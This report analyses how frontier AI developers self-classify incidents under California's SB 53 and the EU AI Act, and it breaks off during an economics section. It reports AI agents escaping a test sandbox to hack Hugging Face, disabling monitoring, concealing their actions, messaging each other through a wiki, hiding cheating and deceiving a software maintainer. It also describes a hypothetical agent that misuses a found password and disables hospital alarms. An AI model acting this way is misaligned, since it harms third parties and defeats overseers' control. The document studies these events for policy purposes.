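# Underreporting and self-classification in frontier AI developers' incident reports

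## What developers must report and how an event becomes a report

Incident reporting laws in the European Union (since August 2025) and California (since January 2026) require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to tell a public body about certain serious events involving those models. Under both laws, the developer itself decides whether an event meets the reporting threshold, the legal test that makes a report due. This decision is called self-classification. A developer can overreport by filing events that fall short of the threshold, or underreport by leaving out events that meet it. Completeness is the share of reportable events that are eventually reported to the public body.

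California's reporting duty had its first well-known case in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. Hugging Face spotted the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI traced it to its own test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI then published an account of the incident. Mission Local reported that a deputy director of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives the reports, told legislators at a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

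He may well have been right, because California's definition depends largely on death, injury and catastrophic harm, and the hack hurt nobody physically. But he gave his view after OpenAI had made the facts public. Hugging Face had reported a break-in to law enforcement, according to The National (2026), and OpenAI said that it had also spoken to law enforcement and other authorities. But OpenAI supplied the link between the break-in and a frontier model under test. If the company had decided privately whether the incident met the threshold and said nothing publicly, Cal OES would have had no decision to check. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the hearing, said there that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

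### Who reports what, to whom, and by when

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A company that also had revenue of more than $500 million the year before, counting its affiliates, is a "large" frontier developer and has extra duties, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

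Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must notify an appropriate authority, which may be a police force, within 24 hours, according to the text of the section reproduced by CounselStack, a legal database. The section doesn't require that authority to pass the notice on, so Cal OES learns of the most serious incidents only if the developer also reports to it. There is some doubt whether the developer must do so, because the 15-day rule is "subject to" the 24-hour rule.

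A filing must give the date, a short, plain description, whether the incident arose from internal use of the model, and the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident. A developer therefore explains its classification to the state only when it decides that an event qualifies. The section does not require it to tell anyone about an event that it considered and judged not to qualify.

Members of the public can also file reports through the portal on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, although Cal OES must review only those from developers. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but Cal OES publishes an anonymised, aggregated summary each year of the incidents it has reviewed. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the State of California's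 register of reports that agencies owe the Legislature. Cal OES may also designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent. A developer can then meet its duty under SB 53 by declaring that it will follow that rule, even if the rule requires no report to California.

A large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which the Attorney General can seek in court. The National Law Review lists this penalty only for large developers, so smaller frontier developers seem to be required to report but not subject to the fine. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, late amendments lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed some kinds of critical safety incident to events that actually result in harm.

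In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act sets the reporting duty for providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and where appropriate to national authorities. The Act sets no deadline in days, but a code of practice that independent experts drafted in 2025 does. Companies sign the code voluntarily, and those that don't must show by other means that they comply with the Act. Signatories commit to a first report within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death,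 and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. These deadlines run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. Signatories also commit to follow-up reports at least every four weeks while the incident lasts and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

Fines under Article 101 can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Act as adopted let the Commission impose them from 2 August 2026. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million, compared with up to $1 million per violation in California. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the EU regime also covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any US state law.

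New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, is the first US law to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). California and New York only require developers to disclose whether they use outside evaluators, so Illinois is the only one of the three states that guarantees an outsider who could find an unreported event.

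### Five steps from an event to a statistic

An event is counted in an official summary only if people detect it, recognise what it is, pass it upward, classify it against the reporting threshold, and file a report. An event can easily be lost at one of these steps, as the following invented example shows.

Suppose a hospital rents an AI agent, a model that carries out computer tasks on its own, to tidy up its server settings. The agent lacks a permission it needs, so it uses an administrator's password it finds in an old log file. It then switches off a service that seems to produce only noise, but that service carries alarms from bedside monitors to the nurses' station. No alarm gets through for forty minutes, and a patient suffers an injury that a prompt response would have prevented. On most readings, this belongs in California's record because a model bypassed its limits and a person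 was physically harmed.

The event may go unreported because it leaves no trace that the developer can see. The hospital may have downloaded the model and run it on its own machines, or the developer may have agreed to keep no logs of the hospital's sessions. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study that Governor Gavin Newsom requested, that developers of freely downloadable models may be ill-equipped to track what happens to them after release.

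Even if the logs exist, a person or monitoring program still has to notice this run among millions. A developer that checks one session in twenty for misbehaviour (a monitoring coverage of 5 percent) will most likely miss it. The hospital knows about the injury but may attribute the outage to its own IT staff, so nobody recognises the incident until someone compares the developer's log with the patient's chart. Agents can also interfere with detection. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

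Suppose an alert shows an engineer that an AI agent used a password it should not have had. The engineer logs a permissions bug, fixes it and closes the ticket. The engineer has done the job well, but the people in the company who know the reporting law never hear of the event. SB 53 regulates this step only lightly. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* explains that large developers must describe in a published safety framework how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Each company writes its own procedure.

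Or the ticket does reach the lawyers, who have to classify it. Did the agent cause the injury, or did the hospital, by running its alarms through a service that anyone with the right password could stop? Was it a loss of control at all, when the hospital had given the agent wide rights over its servers? Two careful lawyers could disagree, and if the answer is no, the event ends as a memo in a company folder. A different test can also sort the same facts differently. An entry in an automated news monitor, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), labels the July break-in an incident because it compromised another company's infrastructure. (Software writes these labels, and they are not the OECD's official view.)

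A developer that decides an event is reportable must still file the report. It may miss the 15-day deadline while outside counsel reviews the draft, or call the police within 24 hours and assume it has nothing more to file. Even a filed report may add little to the yearly summary, because Cal OES must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

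Losses compound at each step from detection to filing. Let *d* be the share of reportable events that somebody detects (an event without a trace counts as undetected), *r* the share of those that staff recognise and pass upward, *k* the share of those that the company classifies correctly, and *f* the share of those that it files. Completeness is then *d* × *r* × *k* × *f*. If each share were 80 percent, the state would receive about 41 of every 100 reportable events. Completeness also cannot exceed the share at the weakest step. If a company detects only a fifth of its reportable events, completeness cannot exceed 20 percent, however well the company handles the later steps.

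### Four causes of a missing report

The hospital event may never reach Cal OES because of an honest misjudgement, in which somebody had the facts and tried to apply the test but got the answer wrong. Examples are the engineer who saw a permissions bug and a lawyer who misreads a medical record.

In a narrow but defensible reading, by contrast, the lawyer sees that the text allows two answers and picks the one that requires no report. Outsiders can rarely settle a dispute over such a reading. A similar dispute, though not about an incident report, arose in February 2026, when a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI said it believed that it complied, and the Attorney General's office told Fortune (2026) that it could neither confirm nor deny any investigation.

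A developer can also fail to report an incident because it did not look for one. SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so a developer that discovers nothing cannot miss it. California made an accusation of roughly this kind when it sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under its unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped, and that by the company's own account it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. The state apparently could not tell from outside the company whether OpenAI had ignored the signs or missed them. No court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI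 lab has identified.

Deliberate concealment, where a company knows a report is due and withholds it, is the most serious cause of underreporting and perhaps the hardest to prove. Inside the company, SB 53 guards against it mainly by protecting whistleblowers. These protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, but late amendments removed them for contractors.

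The difference between these causes matters somewhat in law, because the same amendments exempted false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. But a report that nobody filed contains no statement to judge, and in Cal OES's records all four causes look the same as a year in which nothing reportable happened. A fair number of events call for a decision about reporting. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, OpenAI told the Attorney General's Office that, by its own count, it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Possibly none of these events meets SB 53's test, but someone at OpenAI had to make the first judgment about each one.

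The causes call for different remedies. Clearer definitions leave less room for narrow readings, while fines and whistleblowers mostly address concealment. If developers fail to look for incidents, the remedy is a duty to monitor. OpenAI itself proposed one on 21 August, in a post asking California to make developers watch models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that such a duty would push costs onto smaller developers and could become a "moat" around the established ones.

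### What the reports are for

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, announced in July 2025 that the bill draws on the California Report (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Bommasani and colleagues base their model on aviation, vaccines and cybersecurity, where public agencies have long collected reports of malfunctions, medical complications and near misses. They expect four benefits for AI. Regulators would learn of harms that nobody had anticipated. Companies would fix problems before they led to costly accidents, and pooled reports could reveal a weakness that several systems share. Government and industry would warn each other faster. The system would also be fairly cheap, since a company would bear costs only after an incident.

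Missing reports harm some of these purposes more than others. A warning can still be useful if only one developer in five files it, provided that the other four have the same flaw. But if four in five stay silent, a count of incidents will be far too low, and readers can't tell by how much. Catching unforeseen harms probably suffers most, because engineers are least likely to recognise an unfamiliar kind of event and reporting thresholds are least likely to cover it.

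Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance even where reporting is mandatory, such as for adverse reactions to vaccines. They conclude that reporting systems may work better where the reporter and the regulator both want the risk dealt with, or where the law offers a safe harbour to those who report. They add that a company must be equipped to monitor for an event before it can report one accurately.

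They advised starting with a narrow scope. Other fields have used criteria so inclusive that they risk "drowning signal in noise", and a tight definition makes early reports more consistent. They also advised that regulators then review the results and widen the criteria where they find gaps, and that users be able to report voluntarily alongside developers. California did start with a narrow scope, and Cal OES still defends that choice. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

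California does not appear to have widened the reporting duty yet. The law requires the state to review its terms every year, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, but OpenAI made its request ten days before the legislative session closed on 31 August. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* lists notable bills that Newsom had signed by the end of September, including two on independent AI auditors and verifiers. None of the listed bills changes the reporting duty, but the list is incomplete. Unless a less prominent bill changed the duty, Cal OES will compile its first yearly summary under the same threshold that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet.

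## What the legal definitions leave to the developer's judgement

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of four kinds of event, three of which require that someone has already been harmed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill for a September hearing, lists them. The weights clause covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), or their alteration or theft, when this results in death or bodily injury. The loss-of-control clause covers loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. The catastrophe clause covers harm from the "materialization" of a catastrophic risk, a term the bill defines at length. The deception clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, but only under two further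 conditions.

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote the same four clauses from the enacted law and note that the final version of New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition, so any ambiguity in the wording will carry over to New York.

### Injury and size

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, but the theft becomes reportable only if it results in death or injury. Suppose thieves copy the weights and use the model a year later to sabotage a factory abroad, injuring a worker. The developer may never learn of the injury. If it does, it must decide whether the injury "results" from the theft or from what the saboteurs later chose to do, and the clause sets no limit on how long the causal chain may be.

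A minor injury to one person is enough harm to meet the loss-of-control clause. "Loss of control" is harder to judge, because the committee's analysis does not list it among the bill's defined terms. If an agent ignores an order to stop until an engineer cuts off its access ten seconds later, lawyers could disagree about whether control was lost. The clause does not cover damage without injury, so a developer would owe no report under it if an agent destroyed a bank's records at a cost of $900 million.

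The catastrophe clause would not apply either, because the loss is too small. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or carry out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. A fall in share value does not count as damage, and the definition excludes risks from information that was publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

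The developer has to interpret "foreseeable" and "material", but the size test probably excludes more events than either word. Whether an event meets that test depends on what counts as a "single incident". If one flaw leads copies of an agent to corrupt drug records at 30 hospitals, and two patients at each suffer serious harm, the developer could count one incident with 60 victims or 30 incidents with two victims each. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's open problems, since nobody has settled when an AI incident begins and ends, or how to count harm that one model causes across many deployments.

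"Materialization" can also be read two ways. On the strict reading, a catastrophic risk materialises only when the harm exceeds the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. On the loose reading, it materialises when the foreseen kind of event occurs, and any resulting harm counts. The strict reading fits the text better, because the size of the harm is part of the definition of the risk, and a company's lawyers would have good reason to prefer it. The choice matters most for misuse. When a model follows a customer's instructions, no one has lost control of it and it has deceived no one, so usually only the catastrophe clause can apply. On the strict reading, a developer would have nothing to report if a customer injured 40 people with a model's expert help.

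### The deception clause

Only the deception clause covers events that have hurt nobody. Sidhu and colleagues point out that its wording therefore determines whether an event is reportable before harm occurs.

The definition requires the model to have used "deceptive techniques". Editing a log to hide a forbidden action clearly qualifies. Crashing the logging service defeats the monitoring, but it is deceptive only if the model made the crash look like an accident, and the developer would have to judge that from the model's records.

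The model must also have deceived its own developer. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of the year's incidents, describes tests that the UK government's AI Security Institute ran in late July 2026. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, including inventing identities to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The clause does not apply to this deception of an outsider unless the agents also deceived Anthropic or OpenAI.

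The first of the two further conditions is that the deception happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Developers build tests to elicit deception, and without this exclusion they would have to report to the state every test that caught a model deceiving. But "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, so on a literal reading the exclusion doesn't cover deception during a test of some other skill. Whether a test was designed to elicit deception depends on the developer's intentions, and the main evidence of those is in documents that the developer wrote.

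The second condition, that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", is hard to apply. It sets no baseline for the increase, so a developer could compare the risk with its estimate from the day before, with its last formal assessment, or with the previous model. It is also unclear whether the risk counts as increased when a developer discovers that it was already higher than estimated. A model caught deceiving its monitors in June may have had the same tendency since training ended in March. Large developers also define their own thresholds for catastrophic capabilities in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires them to publish, so each company measures the increase by its own standard.

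### The Hugging Face intrusion, clause by clause

The intrusion of July 2026 is a good test of these clauses because OpenAI has published a lot about it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing several models under reduced safeguards, and the incident was driven mainly by an internal-only research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. On their way out, the agents communicated through unauthorised channels and exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that about 700 agents took part in the attack and that no human directed it.

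California's SB 53 covers internal use, so it doesn't matter that the model was never on sale. No one was injured, so the weights clause and the loss-of-control clause don't apply, although "loss of control" describes the event well. The conduct also matches two entries in the definition of catastrophic risk, an unsupervised cyberattack and evasion of the developer's control, but whether it meets that definition depends on the size of the harm. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, a German news report, describes an attack of some 17,600 actions that did not affect other customer-facing models or datasets. Harm on that scale is far below the threshold of $1 billion in damage.

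The remaining category is deception. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) describes an agent that tried to hide its actions. The first part of the clause fits if the agent was hiding from OpenAI's monitors, but not if it was hiding only from Hugging Face. The evaluation exclusion probably does not exempt the incident, because the agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests skill at exploiting software vulnerabilities, not at deceiving the developer. OpenAI could reply that a hacking test with reduced safeguards invites every kind of evasion, including this kind.

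The arguments are more evenly balanced on catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents escaped isolation and broke into a company without being instructed to, and the same conduct against a hospital network or payment system could be a disaster. But OpenAI had deliberately lowered the safeguards, and it was running the test because it already took the model's hacking ability seriously. A lawyer could argue that the incident demonstrated a risk already in the company's assessments and so showed no increase. The Cal OES official who told legislators that the hack fell short of the threshold had a strong case on three of the four clauses. The deception clause could have supported a report, but whether OpenAI owed one depends on facts about the agents' concealment and the company's earlier risk estimates that OpenAI is best placed to know.

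Hardwareluxx reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack and found three in which Claude models had entered other organisations' live systems. A misconfiguration had left the test environments connected to the internet, and the models got in through weak passwords or unprotected access points. Lemieux and Abouzeid count four such incidents, including one in which 15 machines installed a malicious software package. The deception clause hardly applies to these incidents, because the models did not need to trick Anthropic to get out. Two intrusions that look alike to the victim can therefore fall on opposite sides of California's threshold, depending on whether the developer had secured the test environment.

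### The European definition

The EU test has no numerical threshold like California's 50 people or $1 billion. Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, an event involving an AI system is a serious incident if it results, even indirectly, in death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death is enough, and harm counts even if the model was following a criminal's instructions. The definition does not cover near misses.

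The definition of a serious incident refers to AI systems, but Article 55 requires frontier developers to report such incidents as providers of models. A model is the trained network, and a system is a product built around one, such as a hiring tool or a customer service agent. A developer could therefore argue that the malfunction was in its customer's system and that its model worked as instructed. But that argument would leave few incidents for developers to report under Article 55. The more sensible reading is that they must report a serious incident when their model was involved, which is also what starts the reporting deadline under the EU's code of practice.

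The European Commission has published draft guidance that clarifies some of the wording of Article 73, the parallel duty on providers of high-risk AI systems. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the draft treats an indirect causal link as enough, so if a doctor acts on an AI system's wrong medical analysis, the resulting harm to the patient is reportable. The draft sets a higher threshold for fundamental rights infringements than the Act's text does. Another law firm, A&O Shearman, explains that they are reportable only if they interfere significantly with Charter rights on a large scale, for example through discriminatory recruitment software. A frontier developer can use these interpretations for Article 55, but the draft was not written for that article, so the developer is free to adopt only the ones that suit it.

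Read literally, the Act's phrase "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure would exclude a two-day blackout, because the power came back. An outage is usually reversible even when its consequences are not, so a developer has to decide whether "irreversible" applies to the outage or to its consequences.

The Hugging Face intrusion does not clearly fit any of the Act's four harms. It killed nobody, and a hosting service for AI tools is probably not critical infrastructure. It would count as a rights violation only if personal data leaked, and the leak would have to be large if the Commission's approach to Article 73 also applies here. It might count as serious harm to property if the cost of the clean-up is included. The code of practice fits the intrusion better, because it sets a reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches as well as for the Act's harms. TNW's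 *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* confirms that OpenAI is a full signatory. A developer that has not signed could argue that it only has to report the Act's four harms.

### Whether a test can be a reportable incident

The bigger dispute in Europe is whether the AI Act applied to the intrusion. Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews, reports that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model enters the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Experts therefore consider the Act inapplicable to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. TNW raises a similar doubt because Article 55's duties begin once a provider has placed a model on the market, and OpenAI said it never released the model mainly responsible.

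A Commission official disagreed, telling Euronews that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), published by the legal site Lawfare, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch also argue that the Hugging Face case was reportable under the Act, but they warn that future incidents may not be. They add that OpenAI disclosed the events to the AI Office.

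The purpose of the exemption supports the official's view. Lawmakers exempt laboratory work from product rules because its effects stay in the laboratory, and here they did not. The experts have the stronger textual argument. Testing in real-world conditions is deliberate, and OpenAI was trying to do the opposite. An accident doesn't obviously turn one kind of test into the other, and it certainly doesn't put a model on the market. However, OpenAI's account describes evaluations of "several" models. If one of the others was already on sale in Europe, the duty could apply through that model, and the answer would then depend on which models happened to share a test environment that week.

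No court or regulator has decided whether developers must report incidents involving unreleased models to the EU. Hardwareluxx reports that the Commission found the companies' voluntary accounts insufficient and asked both for more information, but it has not found any breach. Until there is a ruling, a developer whose unreleased model escapes during a test has a credible legal argument for not reporting the escape. This gap is large because the incidents that have drawn the most attention in 2026 happened during training and evaluation.

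### Three events under two laws

The two regimes also differ on which harmless events they catch. The table applies both to three events in which nobody is injured.

| Event | California (SB 53) | European Union | What the developer must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights | Not reportable without death or injury | Probably reportable for signatories of the code, as a cybersecurity breach; doubtful under the Act alone | Whether a later injury stems from the theft; whether lost weights are serious harm to property |
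| Agents use a third party's website as a message board | Reportable only if they did it to deceive the developer's monitors and this shows materially increased catastrophic risk | None of the Act's four harms, unless the damage to the site counts as serious | Whether the agents were hiding or merely talking |
| A model deceives its monitors in ordinary internal use | Reportable if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | None of the Act's four harms; perhaps no duty at all if the model is unreleased | How large the risk was before, and whether it rose |

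OpenAI's agents occupied a dormant German wiki for about two months in spring 2026 and, by TNW's account, wrote roughly 18,000 posts there, many of them messages to one another. They stole nothing. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* concludes that the case does not fit cleanly into either of the code's categories, security breach and serious harm. OpenAI at first kept quiet about it. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, the company said it had done so because the activity did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

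Yet OpenAI later filed an incident report about the wiki with the Commission, which confirmed the filing but did not give its date. Nobody has said which obligation the report was meant to satisfy. The event may have met the threshold, making the report late, or OpenAI may have overreported while under heavy scrutiny. Filing carries relatively little legal risk, since the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as the law firm act legal explains in its guide *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Either way, OpenAI appears to have changed its assessment of the same facts within months.

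The third event, or something close to it, has also happened. NDTV describes an unreleased OpenAI model that, during training, passed on instructions to ignore the company's orders and conceal cheating. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI found 27 instances of a model editing the summaries it used to continue its work. The exclusion for evaluations designed to elicit deception would not help OpenAI much, because training is not such an evaluation. Whether the case counts as an incident depends almost wholly on catastrophic risk. OpenAI published the case itself, but reports to Cal OES are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether it also filed one.

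### The companies' own rules

OpenAI published that case on 16 September 2026 under its own new rules. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* covers how the company tracks, investigates and discloses misalignment, which Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* describes as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. That is far broader than either law's definition, because it requires no injury or damage and covers models in training.

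At OpenAI, any employee may flag a case, and senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether to investigate it, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Investigators establish what happened, what remains unknown and whether anyone outside the company was affected, then put the case on one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases go on a slow track with no fixed timetable and may involve notifying third parties. A published report describes the behaviour, how OpenAI discovered it, any harm and what the company will do next.

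The Korea Times reports that the Hugging Face incident would have gone on the slow track. The statutes do the opposite, setting shorter deadlines for worse events. Complicated investigations can reasonably take longer, particularly when another company's security is involved, but this leaves the framework with no commitment on timing for the cases that matter most to the public.

Publication is also discretionary. ITPro notes that employees may request disclosure but that technical staff decide. Gulf News adds that the framework does not oblige OpenAI to publish every unusual output, and The Indian Express reports that the company intends to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators. OpenAI describes the six reports that came with the framework as an initial set. They reveal a good deal about what models do, but they are not a full account of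 known cases and do not show how often misalignment occurs or how many similar cases stayed internal.

OpenAI handles reports to governments separately, under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has a section on identifying critical safety incidents with headings for detection and triage, investigation and external reporting. The two sets of rules can therefore lead to different decisions about the same event. OpenAI might publish a misalignment report but judge that it doesn't have to report the event to California, or it might file a report with the EU without informing the public. The company says it is also working on a mechanism for reporting incidents to the US government.

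SB 53 obliges large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but the developers also interpret those frameworks. This has already caused one dispute, which Fortune reported was over the wording of OpenAI's framework. In a February 2026 complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, the watchdog Midas Project argued that the model's high cybersecurity rating triggered special safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI disputed that reading.

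OpenAI says that no industry-wide framework sets explicit standards for disclosing misalignment. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have disclosed similar incidents, but months after they happened. Sidhu and colleagues find that companies lack common standards more generally and have no agreed system for classifying incidents. So one developer could publicly report the same behaviour that another handles only internally, without either breaking a rule.

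### OpenAI's request to amend SB 53

OpenAI has also proposed changing the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August 2026 the company asked for developers to be required to monitor models in training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents", meaning those in which a model could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential data. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development, to stop models from circumventing internal controls.

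The request effectively describes the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that OpenAI thought the existing text did not clearly cover it. SB 53 does not currently require developers to monitor training runs and evaluations, and none of its four clauses mentions a break-in at another company. The request does not show that OpenAI owed no report in July, since companies sometimes ask for clearer law because the current law could be read against them.

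The proposal would create only a duty to monitor, so a developer that found a model attacking a stranger's servers during training would not have to report it to Cal OES unless the legislature also changed the definition of a critical safety incident. The proposal would not cover the wiki either, because anyone could edit the site and the agents are not known to have taken confidential information from it. Nor would it cover a model that hid its cheating from OpenAI. However, because its wording includes "could", it would cover failed attempts, which California's injury clauses and the EU definition do not.

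### A narrow threshold or a broad one

The legislature narrowed the definition in late amendments, which the committee's analysis describes as a response to opponents' concerns. Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed it unless amended.

But there are better arguments for a narrow threshold than industry's objections. A broad threshold would create more sorting work as well as the noise that the California Report warned of. Sidhu and colleagues note that monitoring systems already produce high volumes of alerts that people have to check, and that the load may grow with the systems. A broad rule would also have to specify whether a developer must file one report or 27 if a model edits its summaries 27 times. Self-classification is another reason for a narrow threshold. Deaths and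 injuries appear in hospital and police records, so outsiders can sometimes check the developer's answer, but there are no such records for "materially increased catastrophic risk". A broader threshold that used more phrases like it would give developers more decisions to make in private.

One reason to include near misses is that there have been few harms to learn from. Sidhu and colleagues observe that mature high-risk fields collect near misses systematically and that AI has no equivalent system in wide use, which may keep hazardous conditions out of the data. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of volunteer submissions, accepts "near harm" events, while the OECD's and EU's definitions require harm. Lemieux and Abouzeid, writing in a different context, argue that an AI agent's conduct should not be judged by its outcome because nobody knows the outcome when harm has to be prevented.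 In the UK tests, the malicious code did no harm because a human maintainer refused to merge it. A rule that requires harm would have excluded this case, although the agents' conduct would have been the same if the maintainer had been careless.

These two positions partly reflect different goals. Suppose ten harmful incidents happen in a year and developers report eight, so completeness is 80 percent. The state then widens the threshold to include 190 near misses, which are harder to recognise, and developers report 76 of them, or 40 percent. Completeness falls to 42 percent (84 of 200), but the state now learns of 84 events instead of eight. An agency that wants warnings should prefer the wider threshold, and one that wants a reliable count should prefer the narrower one, or at least record near misses separately.

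The wording of a broader rule probably matters more than its breadth. A clause could name events that an engineer can recognise without estimating catastrophic risk, such as a copy of the weights leaving the company, a model reaching a system its developer had not authorised it to reach, or a model altering or disabling its own monitoring. Under such a clause, OpenAI would have had a hard time arguing that the Hugging Face intrusion was a close case. The developer would still have to notice the event. A list of known failures would also miss the ones nobody has thought of yet, so a legislature would need to keep an open-ended clause as well, and reports under that clause would depend on each company's judgement.

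## What economic theory predicts about self-reporting

When a developer could defend classifying an event as reportable or not reportable, its own interests may decide which it chooses. Economists have modelled this choice since the early 1990s, mostly for firms that pollute. They assume that a firm weighs costs and acts on the result, so their models fit narrow readings of reporting rules, concealment and decisions not to investigate better than they fit honest mistakes.

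### A discount for those who report

Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) builds on Gary Becker's 1968 argument that an agency can save money by checking only some people and fining offenders heavily. If the agency examines each person with probability *p* and fines offenders *s*, an offender expects to lose *p* × *s*. Kaplow and Shavell let offenders report themselves and pay a smaller sum, *r*, for certain. An offender who cares only about money reports when *r* is no more than *p* × *s*. If the agency sets *r* at exactly that amount, offenders expect to lose the same amount as before, so the number of offences doesn't change, but the agency no longer has to examine the people who come forward.

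In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 firms break a rule. The agency examines one firm in ten, at $200,000 each, and fines each offender it catches $10 million. Without self-reporting, it spends $20 million and catches about ten offenders. If it charges firms that report themselves only $1 million, all 100 offenders do at least as well by reporting. If they all report, the agency examines one in ten of the other 900 firms for $18 million and knows of every offence.

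The discount in this example is 90 percent. Kaplow and Shavell observe that real discounts are often modest even where offenders have a good chance of escaping punishment, and they think larger ones would lead to more reports. They add that some offenders underestimate the risk of being caught or don't know they have broken a rule, while others know that they in particular are unlikely to be caught.

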